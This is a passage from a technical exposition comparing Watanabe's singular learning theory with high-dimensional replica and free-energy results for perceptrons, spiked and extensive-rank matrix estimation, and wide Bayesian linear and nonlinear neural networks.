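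| 2 | 0.49 (0.35) | 1.03 (0.74) | 0.69 (0) |
| 10 | 1.18 (0.47) | 2.48 (0.98) | 0.69 (0) |
| Limit of $\lambda(n)/p$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The binary model's scale-dependent coefficient drops from $0.49p$ just below the threshold to zero just above it. The value below the threshold is close to that of a regular model with the same number of parameters.

### Kinks in the free energy

These jumps follow from the form of the formula. For each fixed $q$, after minimizing over $r$, the expression in braces is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $\Psi(q)$. The free energy per parameter is the lower envelope of the negated lines. It changes smoothly when the best $q$ does, but if the best $q$ switches between two distant values, the free energy has a kink and both the generalization error and $\lambda(n)$ jump.

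At fixed $p$, the single $\log n$ coefficient in Watanabe's expansion describes the posterior after every such transition has passed, so it cannot give the value of $\alpha$ at which a transition occurs. The same limitation applies to Gaussian weights when the student sees only $|z|$, the absolute value of the signal. Barbier and colleagues find that without noise the data determine the weights, up to a common sign, once $\alpha$ exceeds 1. Just below 1, the overlap is still well short of complete. With very little Gaussian noise, the jump remains near $\alpha=1$, because the evidence for near-complete recovery then includes a large term proportional to $(\alpha-1)$ times the logarithm of the inverse noise variance. This noisy model has $\lambda=p/2$ on both sides of the jump for every teacher with nonzero weights.

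The replica formula is also less precise than Watanabe's expansion in that it gives the free energy only up to an error small compared with $p$. It therefore cannot show whether there is a $\log\log n$ term or a change in $\lambda$ that does not grow with $p$.

### Mismatched priors and other limits

If the student's prior or likelihood differs from the teacher's, the proof of Barbier and colleagues no longer applies. The replica calculation then needs three overlaps: between student and teacher, between two students, and of a student with itself. Aubin and colleagues prove the resulting predictions for the minimizer of a convex loss with a ridge penalty, using a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes. Their simulations with 1,000 inputs match the predictions closely. They also find that binary and Gaussian teacher weights with the same mean square give the same performance when the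 student uses a ridge penalty. A student with a Gaussian prior therefore has no jump to perfect recovery, even if the true weights are binary, because the transition at 1.245 requires a prior that restricts the weights to two values.

Even after the exact posterior jumps, an algorithm may fail to find the answer. For binary weights, Barbier and colleagues show that generalized approximate message passing, an iterative method that estimates the posterior mean and variance of each weight, reaches perfect recovery only above $\alpha\approx1.493$. They know of no efficient algorithm that succeeds between the jump and this threshold, and suspect that none exists. When the student is given only $|z|$ and the weights are Gaussian, the same method needs $\alpha$ above 1.128.

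Assuming independent inputs is a strong assumption. Features of real data are correlated, and the few overlaps used here may not describe them. The formula also depends on a mean-field structure, in which every weight has a small effect on every label and the problem reduces to one typical weight and one typical label. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) explains that this reduction is not enough for two-layer networks whose width grows with the input dimension, because the overlaps alone do not capture the interactions among so many hidden units.

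## Low-rank matrix factorization in high dimension

Each solvable model so far has been either regular or solved in only one of the two limits. Estimating a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy of it is a singular problem whose learning coefficient is easy to calculate at any fixed size. Mathematicians have also proved a formula for its free energy in the high-dimensional limit, so one can compare Watanabe's theory with the high-dimensional theory on the same model.

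### The spiked matrix

Let $x^0$ be a vector of $N$ numbers, drawn independently from a distribution $P_0$ with mean 0 and variance 1. For each pair $i<j$ one observes

$$Y_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac sN}\,x^0_ix^0_j+Z_{ij},$$

where the $Z_{ij}$ are independent standard normal noise. The signal strength $s$ stays fixed as $N$ grows. The matrix $x^0x^{0\top}$ has rank one, and physicists and statisticians call this the spiked Wigner model. Its parameters are the $N$ coordinates of $x$, so $p=N$. The data do not determine the overall sign, since $x$ and $-x$ have the same outer product.

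There are about $N/2$ observed entries per parameter, but each entry carries a signal of size only $\sqrt{s/N}$. Even if all the other coordinates were known, the $N-1$ entries in row $i$ would together carry Fisher information of only about $s$ on $x_i$. The posterior for each coordinate therefore keeps a nonzero width at fixed $s$, however large $N$ is.

Watanabe's theorem assumes independent observations from the same distribution. Suppose we observe $n$ matrices, all with the same $x^0$ and strength $s_0$. Their average, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, is a sufficient statistic for $x^0$ and has the form above with $s=ns_0$. Increasing $n$ at fixed $N$ is therefore equivalent to increasing $s$, and the scale-dependent learning coefficient $\lambda(n)$ is the slope of the complexity term against $\log s$.

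### The limiting free energy

When $x^0$ comes from the prior, the average of $F_n-nL_n(x^0)$ is exactly the mutual information between $x^0$ and $Y$. Its limit is

$$\frac{I(x^0;Y)}N\;\longrightarrow\;\min_{0\le q\le1}\Big\{\frac s4(1-q)^2+I_0(sq)\Big\}.$$

Here $q$ is the overlap between a posterior draw and the true vector, up to sign. The function $I_0(r)$ is the mutual information between a single coordinate, drawn from $P_0$, and a measurement of it with signal-to-noise ratio $r$. In the notation of the previous section, $I_0(r)=r/2-\psi(r)$. The signal-to-noise ratio in the formula is $sq$ because row $i$ contains noisy measurements of $x_i$ multiplied by the other coordinates, which the posterior recovers only with overlap $q$. The first term corrects for counting each entry in two rows.

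*Information-Theoretic Limits for the Matrix Tensor Product* (Reeves, 2020) credits the conjectured formula to Thibault Lesieur and coauthors, who used the replica method. *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation* (Barbier, Dia and colleagues, 2016) proves it for discrete priors, provided that the expression in braces has at most three stationary points. *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2016) removes both restrictions, requiring only that the prior have a finite second moment, and extends the result to any fixed rank.

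Both proofs first use interpolation to bound the mutual information from above. For the lower bound, Lelarge and Miolane reveal a small fraction of the coordinates, which makes the overlap nearly deterministic, and then calculate how the free energy changes when they add one coordinate. Barbier and colleagues instead analyze a message-passing algorithm on a chain of linked copies of the problem.

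The noise does not have to be Gaussian. *MMSE of probabilistic low-rank matrix estimation* (2015) finds that the limiting error depends on the noise only through its Fisher information, because the signal in each entry is so weak.

For a Gaussian prior, $I_0(r)=\frac12\log(1+r)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q(s-1-sq)=0$, and the minimum is at

$$q^*=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac1s\Big).$$

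Below $s=1$ the posterior has no overlap with the true vector. Above it, the overlap rises continuously from zero. The complexity term per coordinate is

$$\frac IN\to\begin{cases}\dfrac s4,& s\le1,\\[2mm] \dfrac12\log s+\dfrac1{4s},& s>1.\end{cases}$$

Below the transition, the model predicts the data no better than a pure-noise model, to leading order. The term $s/4$ is the log loss per coordinate from missing the signal.

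This transition is much smoother than the jump in the binary perceptron. The free energy and its first two derivatives in $s$ are continuous at $s=1$, and the third derivative jumps. The squared error on the matrix entries, $1-q^{*2}$, also begins to fall from its initial value with zero slope.

### Learning coefficients at a fixed size

Include the diagonal entries of the matrix, with noise variance 2, which does not affect the high-dimensional limit. The population excess loss for one observed matrix is then

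$$K(x)=\frac{s_0}{4N}\,\big\|xx^\top-x^0x^{0\top}\big\|_F^2 .$$

If the true vector $x^0$ is zero, the loss is $s_0|x|^4/4N$. It is below $\varepsilon$ in a ball whose radius is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the prior volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{N/4}$ and $\lambda=N/4$. If $x^0$ is not zero, the loss has two minima, at $x^0$ and $-x^0$, and curves upward in every direction at both, so $\lambda=N/2$, the value for a regular model with $N$ parameters.

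One can check these values with algebra. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the local learning coefficient as half the threshold of the ideal generated by the functions whose squares make up the loss. When the signal is zero and the diagonal is excluded, these functions are the products $x_ix_j$ with $i<j$. Applying the rule for monomial ideals in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) again gives $N/4$. The multiplicity is 2 for $N=2$, where the loss is proportional to $x_1^2x_2^2$ as in the two-weight network from the first section, and 1 for larger $N$.

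Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the learning coefficient $\lambda$, so $\lambda=N/2$ for any nonzero signal, however weak. It is the same at $s=0.5$, where the posterior gives essentially no information about the vector, as at $s=2$, where the overlap is one half.

### The slope on both sides of the transition

With a nonzero signal, the mutual information formula gives

$$\frac{\lambda(n)}N=\frac s4\,(1-q^{*2})=\begin{cases}\dfrac s4,& s\le1,\\[2mm] \dfrac12-\dfrac1{4s},& s>1,\end{cases}$$

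where the first expression holds for any prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is for a Gaussian prior. The slope tends to $\frac12$, as Watanabe's theorem requires.

The case of a zero signal needs a separate calculation, because the mutual information formula assumes that the signal comes from the prior. Let $W$ be the noise matrix divided by $\sqrt N$, whose largest eigenvalue is close to 2. For a vector of squared length $Nr$ in direction $u$, the log-likelihood relative to pure noise is $N\big(\frac\theta2u^\top Wu-\frac{\theta^2}4\big)$, with $\theta=r\sqrt s$. Averaging over directions requires the limit

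$$\frac1N\log\mathbb E_u\,e^{N\theta u^\top Wu/2}\to\begin{cases}\dfrac{\theta^2}4,&\theta\le1,\\[2mm] \theta-\dfrac12\log\theta-\dfrac34,&\theta>1.\end{cases}$$

This is a rank-one spherical integral, of a kind whose limit *On the Asymptotic of Coupled Spherical Integrals* (2026) credits to Alice Guionnet and Mylène Maïda. Above $\theta=1$, directions close to the top eigenvector of the noise dominate the average. Including the Gaussian prior on the length and maximizing over $r$ gives a complexity term of zero per coordinate for $s\le1$, and

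$$\frac14\log s-\frac34+\frac1{\sqrt s}-\frac1{4s}\quad\text{for }s>1.$$

Its slope is $\frac14(1-1/\sqrt s)^2$, which tends to $\frac14$. The high-dimensional calculation therefore recovers both learning coefficients, $N/2$ and $N/4$, when $s$ is large:

| $s$ | Complexity per coordinate, real signal | $\lambda(n)/N$, real signal | Complexity per coordinate, zero signal | $\lambda(n)/N$, zero signal |
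|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.375 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 1.176 | 0.475 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 2.305 | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.203 |
| 10,000 | 4.605 | 0.500 | 1.563 | 0.245 |

The slope approaches its limit much more slowly at the singular point, where the signal is zero, because the correction shrinks like $1/\sqrt s$ instead of $1/s$. The slope is within 5% of the limit at $s=10$ when the signal is nonzero, but doesn't get that close until $s\approx1{,}560$ when it is zero.

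At $s=1$ the slope for a real signal is $N/4$, which is also the learning coefficient of a zero signal. This match is a coincidence, not an effect of the singularity at the origin. The slope takes every value from 0 to $N/4$ on the way to the transition. If each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, the slope at $s=1$ is also $N/4$, even though that model has no parameters near the origin and its learning coefficient is zero.

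Take $N=1{,}000$ and matrices of strength $s_0=0.1$. After five matrices, $s=0.5$, the complexity term is 125 nats, and $\lambda\log n$ is 805. After 1,000 matrices, $s=100$, the complexity term is 2,305 nats, and $\lambda\log n$ is 3,454. The difference of 1,149 nats is almost exactly $\frac N2\log(1/s_0)$, a constant in Watanabe's expansion. The transition occurs at $n=10$, but the fixed-size expansion does not locate it, just as it does not locate the jumps in the previous section. The average free energy is smooth in $s$ at any finite $N$, and the transition becomes sharp only as $N\to\infty$.

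The transition matters for comparing models. At $s=2$ and $N=1{,}000$, the log evidence for the rank-one model is about 28 nats higher than for pure noise if the signal is real, and about 5 nats lower if it is not. Below $s=1$, the difference is smaller than order $N$ in either case.

### Sparse signals and fast algorithms

For Gaussian coordinates, principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the leading eigenvector of $Y$, achieves the best possible error. Lelarge and Miolane recount that, for any prior with variance 1, this eigenvector correlates with the true vector only when $s>1$, where their squared overlap is $1-1/s$. A prior with more structure can allow recovery from a weaker signal.

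Suppose each coordinate of the vector is zero with probability $1-\rho$ and otherwise $\pm1/\sqrt\rho$ with equal probability. Lelarge and Miolane find that recovery begins at $s=1$ when $\rho$ is above about 0.09, and at a smaller $s$ when the vector is sparser. In the sparser case, the expression in braces has a second minimum at a large overlap. When this minimum becomes the lower of the two, the overlap and $\lambda(n)$ both jump.

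Approximate message passing, an iterative method that uses the prior, cannot exploit this second minimum right away. In the large-$N$ limit its overlap follows

$$q_{t+1}=1-\mathrm{mmse}(sq_t),$$

where $\mathrm{mmse}(r)$ is the smallest possible squared error in estimating one coordinate from a measurement with signal-to-noise ratio $r$. Near $q=0$, each step multiplies the overlap by about $s$. If $s<1$, a small initial overlap therefore dies out, even when the exact posterior has a large one.

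Barbier and colleagues study coordinates that are 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise. They find a gap between message passing and the exact posterior when $\rho$ is below about 0.041. In their example, $\rho=0.02$ and $s$ is the squared mean square of a coordinate divided by the noise variance. At $s=0.32$, the minimum with the larger error is the lower one. At $s=0.33$, the minimum with the smaller error is lower, but message passing still stops at the other. By $s=0.5$, only the minimum with the smaller error is left, and message passing reaches it. PCA starts to work only at $s=1$. Because the coordinates have a positive mean, message passing always recovers some information about the signal in this example. However, it does not reach the best possible error between the value of $s$ where the smaller-error minimum becomes the lower one and the value where the other minimum disappears.

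Recent work suggests that no fast algorithm closes such gaps. For centered priors, *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) rules out recovery below $s=1$ by estimators that are polynomials in the entries of $Y$ of degree up to a small power of $N$. Fu, Jones and colleagues (2026) show in *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* that, under a stability condition, no polynomial whose degree grows more slowly than $N$ has a smaller limiting error than message passing with the correct prior, while degree proportional to $N$ is enough to approach the optimum. These theorems do not cover every polynomial-time algorithm, but low-degree polynomials include or approximate many of the known ones.

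### Rank proportional to size

An $N\times M$ matrix $X$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 now replaces the vector, and we observe $\sqrt{s/N}\,XX^\top+Z$. Both $N$ and $M$ grow with $\eta=M/N$ fixed. The model has $MN$ parameters and about $N^2/2$ observed entries, so the parameters outnumber the observations when $\eta>\frac12$.

The replica method works at fixed rank because there are only a few overlaps. Here the overlap between two draws is an $M\times M$ matrix. The number of entries grows like $N^2$, as fast as the exponent, so the saddle-point argument no longer works.

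If the entries of $X$ are Gaussian, symmetry rescues the calculation. Rotating $XX^\top$ does not change its prior probability, so one can integrate over all rotations first. This requires the spherical integral, also called the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral,

$$\int e^{\frac N2\mathrm{Tr}(OAO^\top B)}\,dO,$$

where $O$ ranges uniformly over the $N\times N$ orthogonal matrices. Only the $N$ eigenvalues of the signal then remain as variables, while the exponent is still of order $N^2$, and the saddle-point argument works again.

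The logarithm of the spherical integral, divided by $N^2$, has a limit that depends only on the eigenvalue distributions of $A$ and $B$. Maillard and Mourrat (2026), in *Efficient computation of the asymptotics of extensive-rank HCIZ integrals*, explain the solution that Andrei Matytsin found in 1994 and Guionnet and Ofer Zeitouni proved in 2002. One treats the eigenvalue density as a fluid that moves from one distribution to the other in unit time. Among all such flows, one minimizes

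$$\frac12\int_0^1\!\!\int\rho\,\Big(v^2+\frac{\pi^2}3\rho^2\Big)\,dx\,dt,$$

where $\rho$ is the density and $v$ its velocity. Explicit solutions exist in only a few cases, and Maillard and Mourrat provide a numerical method for the others. When the rank grows more slowly than about $\sqrt N$, *On the Asymptotic of Coupled Spherical Integrals* notes that the integral splits into a product of rank-one integrals. At proportional rank this factorization fails.

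Bayes-optimal denoising is one of the explicit cases, because the eigenvalue distribution of the data is that of the signal after adding Gaussian noise. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, give the resulting complexity term per parameter for Gaussian entries:

$$\iota_G(s)=\frac1{8\eta}+\frac1{2\eta}\iint\rho_Y(x)\,\rho_Y(y)\log|x-y|\,dx\,dy,$$

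where $\rho_Y$ is the limiting eigenvalue density of $Y/\sqrt N$.

This formula also agrees with the learning coefficient at large $s$. Rotating the columns of $X$ leaves $XX^\top$ unchanged, which removes $M(M-1)/2$ of the $MN$ directions. For $M\le N$ and a true matrix of rank $M$, the learning coefficient is half the number of directions left, or $\frac12-\frac\eta4$ per parameter in the limit. In the formula, a fraction $\eta$ of the eigenvalues grows like $\sqrt s$, while the rest stay in the noise. A pair of eigenvalues adds $\frac12\log s$ to the double integral if at least one of them grows, which is true of a fraction $2\eta-\eta^2$ of pairs. Multiplying the integral by $1/(2\eta)$ gives $(\frac12-\frac\eta4)\log s$.

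Even a weak signal now changes the whole eigenvalue distribution, so there is no longer a threshold at $s=1$. One can reduce the noise at any $s>0$ by keeping the eigenvectors of $Y$ and shrinking its eigenvalues. For Gaussian entries, this rotationally invariant estimator is optimal.

The same approach extends to indirect observations. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proves a formula for the limiting free energy of a matrix observed through random measurements, which depends partly on the matrix-denoising free energy.

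### The universal and factorization phases

If the entries of $X$ are $+1$ or $-1$, the prior no longer has rotational symmetry. Guilhem Semerjian conjectured that the free energy would be the same as for Gaussian entries, since the limiting eigenvalue distribution is the same. Barbier and colleagues disprove this for large $s$, because the data cannot contain more information about $X$ than its entropy, $\log2$ per entry, while $\iota_G(s)$ grows without bound.

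For smaller $s$, their Monte Carlo simulations with $N$ up to 60 agree with the Gaussian formula. They call this the universal phase, because only the mean and variance of the entries matter. The posterior can reduce the noise in $XX^\top$, but they argue that it cannot identify the columns of $X$. Each column of a posterior draw has a small overlap with most of the true columns and a large overlap with none.

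At a larger $s$, each column of the draw pairs up with one true column. In this factorization phase, the error falls exponentially in $s$ instead of like a power. To calculate the free energy there, Barbier and colleagues single out one row of $X$. Given the other rows, estimating it is a linear regression with $M$ weights, except that the inputs are themselves uncertain. They approximate what the data say about the other rows by an independent noisy measurement of each entry, and choose its noise level so that all rows are equally well known. The result is

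$$\iota_{F}(s)=\operatorname*{extr}_{q,r}\Big\{\frac{rq}2+\frac1{4\eta}\log\big(1+s\eta(1-q^2)\big)-\psi(r)\Big\},$$

where extr selects the stationary point with the lowest value. As $\eta\to0$, this becomes the rank-one formula.

Ayaka Sakata and Yoshiyuki Kabashima had obtained equivalent equations in 2013, but the equations failed for Gaussian entries, so researchers rejected them. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) traces the error to treating the entries of the product matrix as independent, which ignores the correlations from its factored form. Barbier and colleagues argue that the equations are still correct in the factorization phase, which does not exist for Gaussian entries.

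For the full range, Barbier and colleagues predict the smaller of $\iota_G(s)$ and $\iota_F(s)$. Where the two curves cross, the free energy has a kink and the error jumps. This is still a conjecture, and the simulations behind it are small. For $N=20$ and $M=10$, the simulated complexity levels off at 0.583 per entry instead of $\log2=0.693$. The difference is almost exactly $\log(2^MM!)/MN=0.110$, because reordering the columns of $X$ or flipping their signs does not change the data. After the same correction for $N=40$ and $M=20$, they expect the phase transition near $s=7.2$, and the simulated error starts to depart from the Gaussian curve at about $s=6.5$. They do not know whether a continuous non-Gaussian prior also has a factorization phase.

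With binary entries and fixed $N$ and $M$, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is zero, as in the binary perceptron. But in the universal phase, the complexity term and its slope match those of the Gaussian model, whose learning coefficient is of order $MN$. The binary model's coefficient of zero describes the posterior only deep in the factorization phase.

An algorithm may never reach the lower error of the factorization phase. Barbier and colleagues ran Monte Carlo chains for $N=40$ and $M=28$, and only a chain that started at the true $X$ reached it. Beyond $s\approx7.5$, a single chain started at random had a larger error than the estimator that shrinks the eigenvalues, and averaging 32 such chains only matched that estimator. Message passing is optimal at every $s$ in the rank-one problem with binary coordinates, but at proportional rank Barbier and colleagues found no sign that the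 problem becomes easy again, even for very large $s$. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) attributes a similar transition in two-layer networks to the same mechanism.

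## Bayesian networks whose width grows with the dataset

A neural network multiplies its weights together, as matrix factorization does. With $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of width $H$, it has about $dH$ weights, so the number of samples per parameter goes to zero if $d$ and $H$ both grow in proportion to $n$. One can still calculate the free energy of a network with one output, because the labels depend on the weights only through the network's $n$ outputs, one for each sample. The calculation is exact for linear networks but relies on approximations for nonlinear ones, which researchers have tested by sampling.

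### Infinitely wide networks

Consider the network

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt H}\sum_{i=1}^H v_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and every weight has an independent standard normal prior. For a fixed training set, each hidden unit adds an independent random contribution to the $n$ outputs. As $H$ goes to infinity, the central limit theorem makes the outputs jointly Gaussian, with mean 0 and covariance

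$$\Theta(x,x')=\mathbb E_w\Big[\sigma\Big(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w\cdot x'}{\sqrt d}\Big)\Big].$$

Radford Neal derived the infinite-width limit of Bayesian neural networks in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extends it to deep networks. The limit is the neural network Gaussian process, and its covariance function $\Theta$ is called the kernel.

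If the labels $y$ have Gaussian noise of variance $T$, the evidence is a Gaussian density, and

$$F_n=\frac12\log\det(\Theta+TI)+\frac12\,y^\top(\Theta+TI)^{-1}y+\frac n2\log2\pi,$$

where $\Theta$ now stands for the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. This is the free energy of ridge regression with a different covariance matrix, and it is finite even though $p$ is infinite. However, the kernel does not depend on the labels, and the limit requires $H$ to be much larger than $n$. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, point out that realistic networks usually have more training examples than units in their widest layer.

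### One linear hidden layer

With $\sigma(z)=z$, the network has an exact solution at any width. For fixed readout weights $v$, the output is a weighted sum of Gaussian hidden weights. The $n$ outputs are therefore jointly Gaussian with covariance $QK$, where

$$K=\frac{XX^\top}d,\qquad Q=\frac{|v|^2}H .$$

Here $HQ$ has the chi-squared distribution $\chi^2_H$, so $Q$ has mean 1 and variance $2/H$. Only the length of $v$ matters, so the integral over all $H(d+1)$ weights reduces to an integral over one number:

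$$Z_n=\int_0^\infty \rho_H(Q)\;\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,QK+TI)\,dQ,\qquad \rho_H(Q)\propto Q^{H/2-1}e^{-HQ/2}.$$

*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version of this formula, which covers deeper networks and several outputs and involves no limit in $n$, $H$ or $d$.

For large $H$, the density $\rho_H(Q)$ is roughly $e^{-\frac H2(Q-1-\log Q)}$. The likelihood also varies exponentially, at a rate proportional to $n$. When $n$ and $H$ grow at a fixed ratio, Laplace's method gives, to leading order,

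$$F_n\approx\min_{Q>0}\Big\{\frac H2(Q-1-\log Q)+\frac12\log\det(QK+TI)+\frac12\,y^\top(QK+TI)^{-1}y\Big\}+\frac n2\log2\pi .$$

This is the free energy of a Gaussian process with kernel $QK$, plus a penalty for moving $Q$ away from 1. The minimizer $Q^*$ changes the kernel from $K$ to $Q^*K$, which physicists call kernel renormalization. If $H$ is much larger than $n$, the penalty keeps $Q^*$ at 1, so the kernel remains $K$.

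Without noise, and with $n\le d$, the minimizer is

$$Q^*=\frac12\Big[1-a+\sqrt{(1-a)^2+4ar}\Big],\qquad a=\frac nH,\qquad r=\frac1n\,y^\top K^{-1}y .$$

The number $r$ is the ratio of the labels' size to the size that the kernel predicts, and it averages 1 for labels drawn from the Gaussian process itself. If $r=4$, then $Q^*$ is 1.23 with ten hidden units per example, 2 with one hidden unit per example, and 3.26 with one hidden unit per ten examples. As $n/H$ grows, $Q^*$ approaches $r$, the scale that maximizes the Gaussian process's evidence. For $r=4$ and $n=H=1{,}000$, the network's free energy is about 500 nats lower than that of an infinitely wide network.

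### Recovering the logarithm at fixed width

When $n$, $H$ and $d$ grow together, every term in the formula is proportional to $n$ if the eigenvalues of $K$ and the labels' components along its eigenvectors converge to limiting distributions. The formula has no $\lambda\log n$ term.

For example, take $d=10{,}000$, $H=1{,}000$, $n=1{,}000$, noise variance 1, independent standard Gaussian inputs, and a true linear map whose coefficients have mean square 1. Then $Q^*$ is close to 1, and the complexity term is about 340 nats, within a fraction of a nat of its value for ridge regression with 10,000 features. The network has ten million weights, so BIC's penalty is 34.5 million nats. Only $d$ combinations of the weights affect the output, so the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $d/2=5{,}000$, but $\lambda\log n$ is still 34,539 nats. Doubling $n$, $H$ and $d$ doubles the complexity term to 680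 nats.

The same integral gives Watanabe's result if $H$ and $d$ stay fixed while $n$ grows. The matrix $K$ then has $d$ nonzero eigenvalues of about $n/d$. If the true map is not zero, each eigenvalue contributes $\frac12\log n$, and the integral over $Q$ affects only the constant. If the true map is zero, small values of $Q$ matter more, and the evidence relative to pure noise behaves like

$$\int_0^1 Q^{H/2-1}\Big(1+\frac{nQ}{dT}\Big)^{-d/2}dQ .$$

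This integral falls like $n^{-H/2}$ when $H<d$, like $n^{-d/2}$ when $H>d$, and like $n^{-d/2}\log n$ when $H=d$. So $\lambda$ is half the smaller of $H$ and $d$, with multiplicity $m=2$ if they are equal. When $H=d=1$, the model is the two-weight network $abx$ from the first section, and the integral again gives $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$.

### Deeper linear networks

Now let the network have $\ell$ linear hidden layers of width $H$. For fixed readout weights $v$, multiplying $v$ by the last hidden weight matrix gives a vector of $H$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $Q_\ell=|v|^2/H$. This vector acts as the readout of a network with one fewer layer. Repeating the step removes all the hidden layers and leaves the kernel $Q_1Q_2\cdots Q_\ell K$, where the factors are independent and distributed like $Q$ above.

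Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, had already reached the large-size version of this result by integrating out one layer at a time, starting from the output. Without noise, all the factors take the same value $u$, which solves

$$1-u=\frac nH\Big(1-\frac r{u^\ell}\Big).$$

Bassetti and colleagues show that the saddle point of their exact integral satisfies the same equation. Li and Sompolinsky distinguish wide networks, with $H>n$, from narrow ones, with $H<n$. A wide network can fit the data by adjusting only its readout weights, but a narrow one must also change its hidden weights. This difference does not appear in the infinite-width theory, where $n/H=0$.

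For $n=H=1{,}000$ and $r=4$, the equation gives $u=4^{1/(\ell+1)}$. The last column of the table compares each free energy with the limit of large depth, to leading order:

| Network | Factor per layer | Total kernel scale | Excess free energy (nats) |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infinite width, any depth | 1 | 1 | 807 |
| 1 hidden layer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 307 |
| 2 hidden layers | 1.59 | 2.52 | 188 |
| 5 hidden layers | 1.26 | 3.17 | 87 |
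| 10 hidden layers | 1.13 | 3.53 | 46 |

All the finite networks here have the same learning coefficient, $d/2$, for any nonzero true map. The leading penalty $\lambda\log n$ is therefore the same for all of them, and the differences between depths appear in the constant term of Watanabe's expansion.

### Why the evidence favors depth

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) proves exact formulas for the noise-free evidence at any depth, width and $n\le d$, using special functions called Meijer G-functions, and then derives their large-size limits. With a prior weight variance of 1 and $n$ proportional to $H$, the evidence is largest when the depth is a data-dependent multiple of the width. A network of fixed depth generally has exponentially less evidence, but choosing the wrong multiple changes the evidence by only a bounded factor.

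The distribution of the kernel scale explains this. The logarithm of each factor $Q$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/H}$, so the logarithm of the product of all $\ell$ factors has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2\ell/H}$. In a shallow network, the prior fixes the total scale almost exactly, and moving the scale from 1 to 4 lowers the log prior density by hundreds of nats. When $\ell$ is comparable to $H$, the prior spreads over a range of scales, and the same change lowers the log prior density by only a few nats.

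The evidence favors depth here because depth lets the data set the overall scale. A shallow network with a suitable prior variance does as well to leading order. In the example with $r=4$, a variance of 2 in both layers gives a one-hidden-layer network the right scale from the start. If $r=1$, a variance of 1 is already correct and depth makes no difference to leading order. Hanin and Zlokapa regard this ability to adapt the scale as a reason to prefer deep networks when the prior must be chosen without seeing the data. All of these networks compute linear maps, so their argument does not imply that a deep one can represent a better function.

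When the depth $\ell$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large but much smaller than the width $H$, the posterior depends on the architecture only through $\ell n/H$, which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth. With 1,000 examples, a network with 20 layers of width 10,000 has an effective depth of 2, as does one with 40 layers of width 20,000. The evidence rises with effective depth whenever $r$ differs from 1.

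The formula for the log evidence also contains the term $\frac n2\log\frac n2$, which looks like a complexity term but has the opposite sign. It arises because the normalization leaves out the determinant of $XX^\top$, whose logarithm also grows like $n\log n$. Both terms are the same for every architecture, and together they grow only in proportion to $n$.

### Nonlinear networks with one hidden layer

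With a nonlinear activation, the outputs are still Gaussian once the hidden activations are fixed, but these activations no longer combine into one Gaussian vector. Pacelli and colleagues take the Fourier transform of the output distribution, which involves sums $\sum_\mu s_\mu\sigma(h_\mu)$ over the training examples, where $h_\mu$ is one hidden unit's input on example $\mu$. The terms are correlated because the unit uses the same weights on every example. A central limit theorem for dependent variables still makes such a sum approximately Gaussian if the correlations are weak enough and no few examples dominate. The Fourier transform then becomes

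$$\Big(1+\frac1H\,s^\top\Theta s\Big)^{-H/2},$$

which is the linear result with $K$ replaced by the nonlinear kernel $\Theta$. The formulas for the free energy and for $Q^*$ carry over with the same replacement.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is exact in the proportional limit for one hidden layer. They assume that some directions $s$, which violate the theorem's conditions, contribute negligibly to the evidence.

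At zero noise, $Q^*$ cancels from the posterior mean but multiplies the posterior variance. The expected squared error of a network drawn from the posterior is the squared error of the mean plus this variance, so a finite network does better than an infinite one when $r<1$ and worse when $r>1$. Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues tested the theory in *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024), using handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. They sampled the posterior with Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise). With 1,000 examples, finite networks had lower test error than infinite ones on the MNIST task and higher error on the CIFAR-10 task, as the theory predicts. The predictions were accurate across noise levels and prior variances, with small deviations for the narrowest networks.

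### The Wishart approximation for deep networks

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several nonlinear layers. Let $\sigma(h_i)$ be the vector of unit $i$'s activations on the $n$ training inputs. A layer's empirical kernel $\hat\Theta$ is the average of $\sigma(h_i)\sigma(h_i)^\top$ over its $H$ units. In a linear network, given the layer below, $\hat\Theta$ is an average of outer products of independent Gaussian vectors, so it has a Wishart distribution. For any fixed vector $s$, the ratio of $s^\top\hat\Theta s$ to its mean is then a chi-squared variable divided by $H$.

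Baglioni and colleagues assume that the same rule holds in nonlinear networks after passing each layer's fluctuations through the layers above it. They call this the equivalent Wishart ansatz. It gives the free energy

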